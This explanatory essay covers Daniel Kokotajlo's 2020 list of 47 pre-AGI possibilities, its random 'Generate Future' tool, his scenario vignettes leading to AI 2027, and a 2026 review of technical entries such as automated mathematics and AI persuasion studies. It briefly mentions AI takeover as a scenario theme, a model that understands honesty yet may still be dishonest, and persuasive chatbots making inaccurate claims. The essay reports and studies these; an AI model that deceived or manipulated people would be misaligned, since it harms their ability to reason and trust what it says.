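# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Relevant pre-AGI possibilities": a list for imagining the world before AGI

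## What the list was for and what it contains

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* is an annotated list of 47 things that might happen before advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and would matter to people working on AI safety or AI policy. An AGI is an AI system that can learn and competently perform all the tasks that humans do. Kokotajlo published the list on 18 June 2020 on the website of AI Impacts, where he was then a researcher. The group tries to answer questions about the future of AI that matter for present decisions. He is better known today for *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast he later wrote with several colleagues.

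Kokotajlo had noticed that people who reason about advanced AGI tend to picture it appearing in a world basically like the present one, even though he thought almost everyone agrees that the world will probably have changed in important ways by then. Plans made for a world like today's may not fit the world in which they are needed.

Kokotajlo saw two remedies. One is to reason in general terms and hope that the conclusions hold whatever happens. The other is to brainstorm particular changes and check one's reasoning against each. He considered both valuable, but he spent most of his time on the first, so he thought the second might offer some easy gains. Though he did not mention it, working through concrete cases is also often the quickest way to find an unnoticed assumption in an argument that seems general, because one of the cases may break the assumption.

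### How Kokotajlo compiled it

Kokotajlo brainstormed, asked other people for ideas, searched the web and read existing lists, including Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, an article on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and the project list of DARPA, the US military's research agency. He then kept only the entries that were plausible and probably "strategically relevant", meaning roughly that they would change what people working on AI safety or AI policy should do.

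Kokotajlo answered both questions with his own guesses. He spent little time on each possibility and included it when in doubt, so the entries vary a great deal in plausibility and importance. He began the list as a research project but decided it worked better as a blog post, because it was "fundamentally a fun speculative brainstorm". He warned readers not to mistake it for a taxonomy. The page also has a button that draws random futures from the list, using rough probabilities that he told readers not to take seriously.

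So an entry's inclusion is very weak evidence of how likely Kokotajlo thought it was. Several entries are direct opposites of each other.

On the page, Kokotajlo doesn't define "advanced AGI", the event that ends the period. He counted weak, expensive and slow AGI among the things that might come before it, so he presumably meant a system that is highly skilled, affordable and quick to learn.

### The five tags

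Each entry has a title, usually a short explanation, and some ways it might affect how AI turns out. Letters after the title show the kinds of relevance Kokotajlo saw in the entry. The counts below come from the copy Kokotajlo posted on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place.

| Tag | What the change might affect | Entries with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| TML (timelines) | How long it takes to develop advanced AI | 31 |
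| TAS (technical AI safety) | How hard it is, technically, to make advanced AI safe, and what research that requires | 23 |
| POL (policy) | How easily the relevant actors can coordinate to reduce risks from AI, and which policies bear on this | 40 |
| CHA (chaos) | How chaotic the world is | 36 |
| MIS (miscellaneous) | Anything else | 29 |

Two entries also have a tag, ALN, that the key does not explain. It probably stands for "alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, and may be left over from an earlier name for the technical safety tag. Even if those two are counted under technical safety, that tag still has the fewest entries. Kokotajlo evidently expected changes in the world to disrupt the politics of AI more often than the engineering.

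The chaos tag is the least obvious of the five. Kokotajlo included it because he thought a more chaotic world might favour flexible long-term strategies over ones that depend on specific predictions. Chaos might also make wars, new ideologies and shifts in the balance of power more likely.

### The entries

Kokotajlo sorted the entries into six loose categories after he had written the list.

The first category, inputs to AI, has eight entries, most of them about computing hardware. Entry 1 is automated science and research tools, which Kokotajlo thought might speed up technology in general and bring about several other items on the list. Entry 2 is dramatic improvement in hardware, at least as fast as Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Entry 3 is hardware stagnation, which he took seriously because many forecasters in 2020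 expected Moore's law to end soon. In entry 4, he noted that all the hardware relevant to AI research already depended on a handful of locations. If that trend continued, one country or a few acting together could restrict AI research by controlling the supply of chips. Entry 7 is hardware overhang, in which there is already enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI system as soon as someone writes the software. An AGI that appeared during an overhang could grow in capability and prominence very quickly. Entry 8 is the reverse, in which researchers know how to build AGI before the necessary hardware exists, and so cannot immediately copy it to many other machines.

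The "Technical tools" category has seven entries. Persuasion tools (entry 10) would change people's opinions more reliably than anything available in 2020, and people's own reasoning and evidence would protect them less. Governments might use these tools to control populations, and companies to control employees. Theorem provers (entry 11) might help with safety research that involves proofs. Entry 12 is narrow AI that understands human language well, including concepts such as "moral" and "honest". In the same entry, Kokotajlo added that software able to autocomplete code, much as phones autocomplete text messages, could multiply programmers' productivity. Interpretability tools (entry 13) would help people understand an AI system's thoughts, goals and plans.

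The heading "human effectiveness" only loosely fits its eight entries, which range from study drugs to volcanic eruptions. Entry 16 is a deterioration of collective epistemology, the processes by which a society notices problems, discusses them and arrives at the truth. Kokotajlo listed possible causes including online propaganda aided by chatbots and deepfakes, filter bubbles, and general institutional dysfunction. Entry 17 is new and powerful forms of addiction. He cited a figure of 144 minutes a day for the average person's time on social media and wondered whether this was like a new drug that does serious damage until society adapts, though he allowed that the time might serve some useful purpose. He gave one sentence to global economic collapse (entry 21), saying it might slow research or set off other relevant events, such as war.

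The shortest category, attitudes toward AGI, has five entries. Public attention could rise after an impressive demonstration or a bad accident, or fall as other issues crowd it out (entry 24). There could be a rush to invest in AGI, with major nations starting megaprojects, or a rush away from it if people came to see it as they see human cloning (entry 25). Entry 28 is the "warning shot", a convincing real-world example of an AI system failing to do what its makers intended. It might motivate more work on the risks and provide evidence about them.

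The eight precursors to AGI split between biology and software. In biology, entries 29 and 30 are high-resolution brain scanning and a good low-level understanding of the brain, which together with enough computing power might allow researchers to emulate a particular person's brain. But Kokotajlo wrote that, as of April 2020, nobody could accurately simulate even the worm *C. elegans*, although scientists had mapped all the connections between its neurons. In software, weak AGI (entry 33) can do everything humans do but less well than a skilled human. It might still replace many workers if it were faster or cheaper, and it would give safety researchers something to test their ideas on. Entry 36, a sharp acceleration in the automation of human labour, could bring social upheaval and dramatic economic growth.

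The last and largest category, with eleven entries, is shifts in the balance of power. Entry 37 is a major leak from a leading AI project, like Edward Snowden's from the US National Security Agency. Entries 38 and 39 are another pair of opposites. If software for finding security flaws outpaces automated defence, espionage becomes easier, and no AI project may be able to keep a lead for long. If defence outpaces it, a leading project can keep its lead more easily. Entry 42 is a change in the importance of governments, companies or other groups in AI development. For example, governments might nationalise and merge AI companies, or might ignore AI. The last entry, number 47, is the formation of a world government.

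### Checking a plan against the list

Suppose a small research group in 2020 planned to publish safety research and persuade governments to act on it. Many people had some version of this plan, and it is sensible in a world like that of 2020.

Entry 10 matters because the group expects to persuade officials with good evidence. If strong persuasion tools arrive first, officials will also hear from companies and foreign states that have them, and evidence may count for less. The group could respond by approaching officials early, while argument still works, or by helping governments protect their staff from manipulation.

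Under entry 16, the problem arises earlier, after research is published but before it reaches an official. Published research changes policy only if other experts check it, journalists report it more or less correctly, and the public can tell it from noise. If those processes decay, a correct result may have no effect on policy. Kokotajlo added that decay would make the "market" for influencing AI less efficient, meaning that standard strategies would be further from the best available ones and a careful person might find something much better than publishing papers. He also saw a risk for the people trying to influence AI, who would be forming their own beliefs in the same bad environment.

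Entry 42 raises the question of whether governments are the right audience. If governments nationalise AI development, persuading them becomes more valuable than the group supposed, although the people to persuade may work in a defence ministry rather than a science ministry. If governments pay no attention to AI, the group would do better to take its research to the companies. The entries also interact. For example, Kokotajlo mentioned persuasion tools as one way a third kind of actor, such as a religious movement or a criminal organisation, might come to matter.

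The three possible changes don't refute the plan, but they are reasons to move the persuasion earlier and build contacts inside companies as a hedge. How much effort the hedge deserves depends on how likely the changes are, and the list is almost no help in estimating that.

### Reception, and whether the world will differ

*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* drew a small, mostly friendly response, with no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised it in issue 105 of his Alignment Newsletter and gave a favourable opinion. He thought it useful to imagine being in a scenario and then work out what must have happened and what follows, because people otherwise get locked into their own beliefs about the future, which are probably too narrow. He praised reasoning from scenarios, which the button encourages, more than any particular entry.

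A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the list has two entries on the pace of hardware progress and none on algorithms, although better algorithms have often sped up computing more than better hardware has. Kokotajlo replied that he had left such things out because they were too closely tied to timelines, then agreed that the item belonged and promised to add it. The AI Impacts page still has no entry on algorithms, though he later extended entry 18, on drugs to boost mental abilities, to include tutoring software.

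Another commenter asked why Kokotajlo believed that almost everyone expects an importantly different world. This commenter expected by default that the world would not look very different in strategically relevant ways, but strongly endorsed thinking about big changes. Kokotajlo conceded that he might have been overconfident, since he was generalising from the people he had talked to, and added that his bar for strategic relevance was somewhat low.

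The low bar explains a good part of the disagreement. A sceptic who gives each of the 47 entries only a 5% chance should still expect two or three of them to happen. If the entries were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 91%. They are not independent, which lowers that chance but doesn't change the expected number. Whether two or three such changes make a world "importantly different" depends on which ones they are, so the commenter and Kokotajlo could have agreed on every probability and still answered the question differently.

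How likely an entry is to happen before AGI also depends heavily on timelines, the estimates of how long advanced AI will take. If an event has a constant yearly chance *p*, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, that is about 10% over five years and 64% over fifty. Someone who expects AGI within five years should therefore think wars, regime changes and economic collapses much less likely to happen first than someone who expects it in fifty. Short timelines also make some entries almost irrelevant, such as genetic selection of embryos (entry 19), which could hardly speed up research until the children had grown up. Under entry 22, scientific stagnation, Kokotajlo similarly wrote that slower AI research would make the events on the list, though not the technologies, more likely to happen before AGI.

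The number of years left before AGI matters less for changes that AI itself causes. Automated research tools, code-writing software and weak AGI are steps toward advanced AGI, so if it arrives sooner, they do too. More recent versions of Kokotajlo's argument rely on these changes. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the idea that things may already be very different by the time the biggest challenges arrive. Lizka, one of its three authors, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that most preparation could turn out nearly worthless if it assumes "present reality + AGI". She thought that working out which AI changes come first was at least as important as improving timelines.

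That argument assumes continuity, meaning that small transformations tend to happen before the corresponding big ones. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a later essay on which strategic questions can wait for more capable AI, states this assumption explicitly. It treats wars and disasters that might "flip the gameboard" as a separate question. A reader who rejects continuity, and expects AGI to arrive soon and in a single jump from systems that have changed little, can reasonably keep picturing today's world with AGI added. If progress is more gradual, even over a short period, the early effects of AI described in the list still have to come before AGI.

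## The "Generate Future" button and the scenarios made with it

Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal, then his colleague at AI Impacts, built an interactive tool into the page to turn the list into whole futures. Each entry has a box, set to 0 by default, where the user types the probability, from 0 to 1, that the entry will happen in a strategically relevant way before advanced AGI. When the user clicks "Generate Future", the page randomly selects each entry independently with that probability, so an entry set to 0.3 comes up in about 30% of draws. The page then lists the entries that "happen", and the user has to supply the dates, causes and story.

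Anyone who doesn't want to estimate 47 probabilities can load Kokotajlo's own. He spent a few seconds on each and offered them so that busy readers could still have fun clicking the button. The text of the post does not list these values, so the examples below use illustrative numbers instead.

If every box is set to 0.2, a draw contains 9.4 entries on average (47 × 0.2), with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so most draws have between 7 and 12 entries.

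Kokotajlo left the choice to a random draw for two reasons. People who imagine a detailed future usually start from some feature they care about, such as an AI takeover, and add details that seem to fit. They invent a past to justify the ending, whereas in the real world the future follows from the past. He also doubted that he could mentally pick a random future from a list of probabilities.

### Futures that look too crazy

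Kokotajlo once concluded from using the button that his probabilities were systematically too high, because the futures it generated were too crazy. The button is a useful check because it's much easier to see something wrong with a world that has nine upheavals in it than with a list of 47 modest probabilities.

The inference is weaker than it seems, though. Kokotajlo made the list because people picture the future as too much like the present, and that habit could also make a realistic future seem crazy.

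Independent draws also make quiet futures too rare. With every box at 0.2, only about 3% of futures have four or fewer entries. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm, with each entry at 0.05, or turbulent, with each at 0.35. Each entry still has a 20% chance overall and futures still average 9.4 entries, but now about 46% of them have four or fewer. Someone who believed the world was like this and typed 0.2 into every box would see hardly any quiet futures, and might wrongly lower all the numbers.

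### Entries that depend on each other

Kokotajlo called the missing correlations a major limitation. The simplest case is a pair of opposites, such as fast hardware progress (entry 2) and hardware stagnation (entry 3). If a user enters 0.5 for each, a quarter of futures contain both and a quarter contain neither. It's reasonable for a future to contain neither, since progress could be middling. A future with both might make sense over thirty years, with a slump followed by a boom, but hardly over five.

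He suggested that users redo any future that seems silly, flip a coin between contradictory entries, or choose between them based on what else came up. These fixes change the probabilities that the user typed in. Discarding every future with both hardware entries lowers each entry's chance from 50% to 33%, while flipping a coin instead lowers it to 37.5%. That doesn't matter much for a brainstorm, but a user who wants the original probabilities would have to enter higher ones.

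The page also describes another method that mostly avoids the problem. The user enters the chance of each entry happening in the next five years, generates a future, and treats the result as what happened in those years. The user then updates all the probabilities for the following five years based on that history and generates again. Kokotajlo used a separate random number to decide whether AGI arrived in each year.

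This method also makes the boxes easier to fill in, because the user no longer has to guess how long it will be until AGI. A constant 20% chance in each five-year period becomes 36% over ten years and 74% over thirty, so people with different timelines need different numbers under the default method but can all enter 0.2 under the alternate one.

Updating the probabilities between rounds can account for correlations across periods, but not within one. Suppose a large war (entry 45) has a 10% chance in a given five years, and the destruction of a strategic location, such as a chip factory (entry 43), has a 50% chance if there is a war and a 5% chance otherwise. The overall chance of the destruction is then 9.5%, and the two events should happen together in 5% of periods. But the button draws them independently, so both occur in only about 1%. If a war comes up, the user can raise the probability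 of entry 43 only for the next round, not for the period in which the war started.

Shorter rounds would shrink the error and increase the work. Covering thirty years takes 282 estimates in five-year rounds and 1,410 in one-year rounds.

In the 1960s, the futures researchers Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis, which deals with correlations directly. People estimate how likely each event is and how much it would raise or lower the chance of every other event. A random draw determines whether one event happens, the analyst adjusts the remaining probabilities, and the process repeats until every event is settled. For 47 entries, that could mean 2,162 judgements about pairs (47 × 46), although most would be "no effect".

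Many organisations instead use judgement to make scenarios coherent. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK Government Office for Science chose six critical uncertainties and combined them in different ways, drawing on research and expert opinion, to produce five contrasting narratives. This avoids contradictions, but it also lets the writers control which futures appear, which Kokotajlo wanted the random draw to prevent.

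### The 2020 vignette

Kokotajlo used the alternate method to write one detailed future history, beginning in 2020. His first draw gave six entries for 2020 to 2025: dramatically improved hardware, prediction tools, a shift in favour of counterespionage, credible commitment mechanisms, deterioration of collective epistemology, and automation of human labour.

In the story he wrote around them, new chip designs make computation for AI far cheaper. Tesla finishes its self-driving software in 2021 and wins the legal right to run robotaxis by 2023. By 2025 its competitors have caught up, and about ten million Americans have lost driving jobs. Call centres, retail and delivery are also cutting jobs.

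Meanwhile, developers use the cheap computation to run prediction markets whose traders are AI systems. These tools start to revolutionise politics, war and project management, and big companies make their employees enter internal forecasting contests, partly to collect data for the algorithms. Because the same tools can distinguish normal network traffic from an intrusion, defenders gain the advantage over spies. Corporations use blockchain "smart contracts", which partly enforce themselves, to make deals that a government might not uphold. Traditional news media go bankrupt or switch to clickbait and outrage. Most Americans get their news from sites like Reddit and Facebook, and the propaganda there begins to affect what politicians and academics spend their time on.

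Kokotajlo then rolled dice to decide whether AGI would arrive in the next five years, and got 2029. With that date in mind, he revised his probabilities and drew nine entries for 2025 to 2030. Better hardware, prediction tools and counterespionage came up again. The new entries were automated science, interpretability tools, manufacturing consolidation, and changes in public attention, investment and social movements.

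In this second period, people angry about lost jobs form a strong movement to ban or restrict AI. Worries about AI safety become common but also partisan. A study finds that Teslas are slightly more likely to run over black or Hispanic people, and the outcry leads to real progress in understanding what goes on inside AI systems. Investment and the fixed costs of making chips rise sharply, and three corporations in two locations end up producing most of the hardware that matters for AGI. Prediction tools develop into research tools that can pick promising projects and design new AI systems.

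AGI comes from those research tools. Attempts between 2026 and 2028 fail because the systems do well only on their training tasks. Once engineers specify what they mean by generalising, the tools produce an AGI that passes the human range almost at once, so the world never has a period of weak, expensive or slow AGI. The winning company has a four-month lead over its only serious rival. Kokotajlo's scenario ends in 2030, with a superhuman system that its makers only partly understand, decent tools for inspecting it, and rivals with powerful research tools of their own. He wrote that he was not sure what would happen next and asked for suggestions.

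The random draw supplied only the entries here. Kokotajlo added all the connections between them, such as the link from prediction tools to counterespionage. He also knew the date of AGI before he filled in the boxes for the second period. Taking the date into account makes sense probabilistically, because investment and automated research are more likely when AGI is about to arrive. But it also brought back some of the backward reasoning, because the ending now influenced the events that led up to it.

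### Comparing it with what happened

Tesla did not finish its self-driving software in 2021. It started a small robotaxi service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car. By then Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driverless taxis in several US cities, but far fewer than ten million driving jobs had disappeared.

The prediction tools did not arrive on schedule either. Prediction markets grew quickly around the 2024 US election, but mainly because people were using them to bet money. AI forecasting had not transformed politics or war by 2025. Cryptocurrency boomed again in 2021, but corporations did not start routinely using smart contracts to make deals with each other.

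The entries that the first draw left out matter more to the story. They include AI for natural language (entry 12), a shift in public attention (24), a change in investment (25) and a large war (45). By the end of 2025 chatbots were in everyday use, the public was paying far more attention to AI, companies were spending enormous sums on it, and Russia had been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine for almost four years. In the vignette, the AI that changes society before 2025 mostly drives cars, and language models appear only in a passing comparison with GPT-2.

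None of this shows that Kokotajlo's probabilities were bad, because a random draw will sometimes leave out likely events. If he had given each of those four entries a 50% chance, one draw in 16 would still have missed all of them. At 30% each, about one draw in four would have.

Scoring Kokotajlo as a forecaster would require the probabilities in the boxes, but he wrote down only which entries came up, not how likely he had rated them. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If language AI counts as having happened, someone who gave it a 0.7 would score 0.09, and someone who gave it 0.1 would score a much worse 0.81, though either could have generated a future without it. Kokotajlo had also warned that it was ambiguous what would count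 as an entry happening.

It's fairer to criticise the details Kokotajlo added by hand. The draw specified only that automation would speed up, and he added that Tesla finished its self-driving software in 2021. This is some evidence that in 2020 he found it more natural to imagine AI replacing drivers than office workers, though he also mentioned call centres.

### Does imagining scenarios improve judgement?

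The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. As Jason Collins describes the basic design in *Expert Political judgment*, experts rated three possible outcomes of an event, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength, and the ratings were meant to add up to 10.

Tetlock's 2005 book on the project also describes experiments in which experts considered detailed scenarios for the future of a country such as Canada. When they split the possibilities into more and more specific scenarios and judged each one, their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, were more prone to this. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely but can also make it easier to imagine, and people tend to treat what they can easily imagine as probable.

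The button may encourage the same mistake, because a user reads 47 possibilities, many with a list of ways they could come about, and gives each its own probability, with nothing to keep the probabilities consistent. That could be part of why Kokotajlo's were too high.

In a 1993 study, Paul Schoemaker, a researcher in business strategy, found that people gave wider confidence ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. This is probably an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow. His result is compatible with Tetlock's, because imagining several futures might make people both less sure of their favourite one and too ready to believe in the others.

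Training in probability has stronger evidence behind it. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module of less than an hour in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments on world politics. The module improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11% over a control group. It taught people to avoid common biases, so the result doesn't show that writing scenarios would help. Another module in those tournaments taught people to generate new futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change.

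A structured procedure is not enough to make judgments more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a technique in which analysts check the evidence against several explanations, did not improve accuracy. Analysts gave different answers depending on how finely the possibilities were divided, whether or not they used ACH. The average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to be consistent and then combined them across analysts.

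Users of the button could apply this with little effort by checking that the probabilities of contradictory entries don't add up to more than 1, and by averaging several people's probabilities before clicking. Nobody seems to have tested whether the button itself improves forecasts.

### From the button to *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo kept writing future histories, but he soon stopped relying on random draws. In June 2021 he and Katja Grace of AI Impacts held a two-day online workshop where people wrote vignettes, criticised the implausible parts of each other's, and revised them. The announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, directed people who wanted help getting started to a "random future generator", which was almost certainly the button. It credited John Salvatier with the idea for the event, and there's no good evidence that the workshop grew out of the button.

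A few months later, AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) described the same cycle of drafting, criticism and revision, repeated until there were few objections about realism. The project had no systematic way of choosing which scenarios to write. Critics can catch a step that makes no sense, but they are less likely to notice that none of the scenarios includes a war.

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for the workshop. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. This is the alternate method's step-by-step conditioning in one-year rounds, without the dice. He made the same complaint about the usual approach: "Most stories are written backwards." But he was now trying to write the most plausible detailed history he could, which made the result much easier to compare with events. He had already changed his mind about robotaxis.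 In the new story's 2023, self-driving cars don't seem to be coming any time soon, and everyone is talking about chatbots.

It held up much better than the 2020 vignette. *AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo wrote with four others, credits it with predicting AI systems that reason in written steps, broad chip export controls, and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander listed some misses in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). The US restricted chip exports in late 2022 rather than mid-2024 as predicted, AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda had not happened. Both assessments come from Kokotajlo's collaborators, so they are probably somewhat generous, but the dates are easy to check.

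Other people took up the method. In 2024, *Scenario forecasting workshop* described an event "in the vein of" the 2021 scenario, where participants wrote scenarios in five stages and then discussed them in groups of three. For example, they asked each other how soon they would expect superintelligence if a scenario had come true up to a given stage. Nearly all of the 23 survey respondents said the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. The organisers did not measure whether anyone's forecasts improved.

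*AI 2027* continues the 2021 scenario. In an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo said that he had originally meant to continue his predictions to AGI and beyond, but "chickened out" and published only the years up to 2026.

For *AI 2027*, the team again wrote one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending. When they reached the end, they scrapped the draft and started again. They chose an ending in advance only for a second, more hopeful branch, which they wrote to show how things could go well. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies. Other players' decisions can surprise a writer much as the random draw did in 2020.

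Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, has since wondered whether the scenario had enough surprises. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he imagined that some very crazy event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. He thought that perhaps he and his co-authors "should have sampled more crazy things happening", although this would have made the scenario easier to criticize, because any particular crazy event is very unlikely.

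## Automated science, persuasion and other technical entries, checked against 2026

Entries 1 to 15 cover the inputs to AI and the technical tools that might arrive before AGI. For an entry to count, the technology has to exist and meet the test of strategic relevance that Kokotajlo set for the button. Better 3D printers, for example, count only if someone planning for AGI has a reason to care about them.

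The table gives each entry one of four verdicts. "In part" means the technology arrived without most of the effects Kokotajlo described, or for only some of the uses. "Not happened" means not yet, because the period the list covers hasn't ended. An entry is undecidable if its wording allows opposite answers or if the answer depends on what the world looks like when AGI arrives.

| Verdict in December 2026 | Entries |
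|---|---|
| Happened | 1 (automated science), 4 (manufacturing consolidation), 12 (language AI) |
| Happened in part | 9 (prediction tools), 10 (persuasion tools), 11 (theorem provers), 13 (interpretability tools) |
| Not happened | 3 (hardware stagnation), 5 (advanced additive manufacturing), 6 (resource glut), 14 (credible commitment), 15 (coordination tools) |
| Undecidable | 2 (dramatically improved hardware), 7 (hardware overhang), 8 (hardware underhang) |

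Seven of the fifteen entries have happened at least in part, but this is very weak evidence of Kokotajlo's accuracy. The list, like the vignette, gives no serious probabilities to score. Its wording is also loose. Entry 9, for example, describes tools that are dramatically better at predicting "some important aspect of the world", and a generous judge can nearly always find one that qualifies.

The list includes pairs of opposite outcomes, so some entries are almost certain to come true. When AGI arrives, there will either be plenty of hardware to run it on or there won't, so either overhang or underhang will probably happen. Fast hardware progress and stagnation leave only a little room between them. The consolidation of chip manufacturing was already well advanced when Kokotajlo wrote that entry. We learn more from how each entry came about, and whether it had the effects he expected, than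 from whether it came true.

### Science and proofs

Automated science is the entry that has most clearly come true, and the best figures come from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, with very little human help.

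A company chooses which results to publish, so an outside count is useful. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. The AI results were not mostly for problems that a lucky counterexample could settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

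Mathematics is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check a proof. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for a proof checker. A chemist still has to run the experiment, but AI research is also mostly done on computers, and AI companies now use their models for a growing share of it. Kokotajlo had this kind of relevance in mind when he gave the entry a timelines tag.

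Theorem provers are a more awkward case. The capability is far beyond what most people expected in 2020. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. For comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a secure operating system.

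But Kokotajlo listed provers because they might help with the kinds of alignment research that involve proofs, and there is much less evidence that they are helping there. Someone has to state a theorem precisely before anyone can prove it. People can do that for "this program never crashes with a memory error", but nobody knows how to write "this AI system is honest" as a formula.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification. Better provers help with the verifier but do little for the other two parts, which are probably harder. Verified software can also make it harder to break into the computers that run AI systems, which is a different safety benefit from the one in the entry.

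### Language and code

Kokotajlo's most concrete hope for language AI was code autocompletion, which arrived about a year after his list. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed.

A user of a current coding agent describes a feature or a bug, and the agent reads the existing code, plans the change, writes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI system's changes. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

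The entry was right about the direction of the change but greatly understated its size. Autocompletion speeds up a programmer who still decides what every line should do. With an agent, the programmer mostly decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result, and can run several agents at once.

The entry also included AI that understands concepts such as "moral" and "honest". Today's models can discuss both at length and apply them sensibly to new cases. But a model that understands honesty may still be dishonest, and alignment researchers worry more about that.

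### Persuasion tools

Kokotajlo suggested that persuasion tools (entry 10) might draw on huge amounts of data about how people respond in different contexts, coach a user on convincing someone, or talk to the target directly. He feared that they could be used to control populations and employees, that a group in a conflict could use them to recruit spies and infiltrate its enemy, and that public discussion could break down.

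He expanded on the entry five months later in an essay, *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that collective epistemology would get worse, but not massively. He worried mainly that ideologies could use the tools to win converts and make existing followers more committed. He thought even small improvements in persuasion could matter a great deal, and gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. About a year later, he was still unsure whether chatbots would ever be a big deal as persuasion tools.

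Most of the good evidence since then is about chatbots. The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which had instructions to argue for a particular side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and telling it to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6.

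The results don't fit Kokotajlo's picture of data-driven manipulation very well. Giving the model personal information about the user added only about 0.4 points. The researchers also used data from more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. This method is close to what the entry described. It added 2.3 points for open-source models that the researchers had given only generic chat training, but only about 0.6 for the leading companies' models.

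The number of checkable claims the AI made mattered most to how persuasive it was, and the methods that made it more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the best methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Choices between candidates are harder to shift. In a *Nature* paper published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers, put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and noted that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) pointed out that the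 participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. In ordinary life, many of them could have closed the chat window.

#### Against human experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat ordinary people at persuasion by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours, and could win up to £1,000.

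The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. After eight hours with it, they were only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. This is some evidence against coaching as a route to powerful persuasion, although the debaters used the tool only for practice, not for advice during a live conversation.

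The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Kokotajlo imagined persuasion tools against which a person's reasoning and evidence would offer little protection. The results are mixed. The AI persuaded people by giving them reasons, and its lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. But inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

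#### From opinions to control

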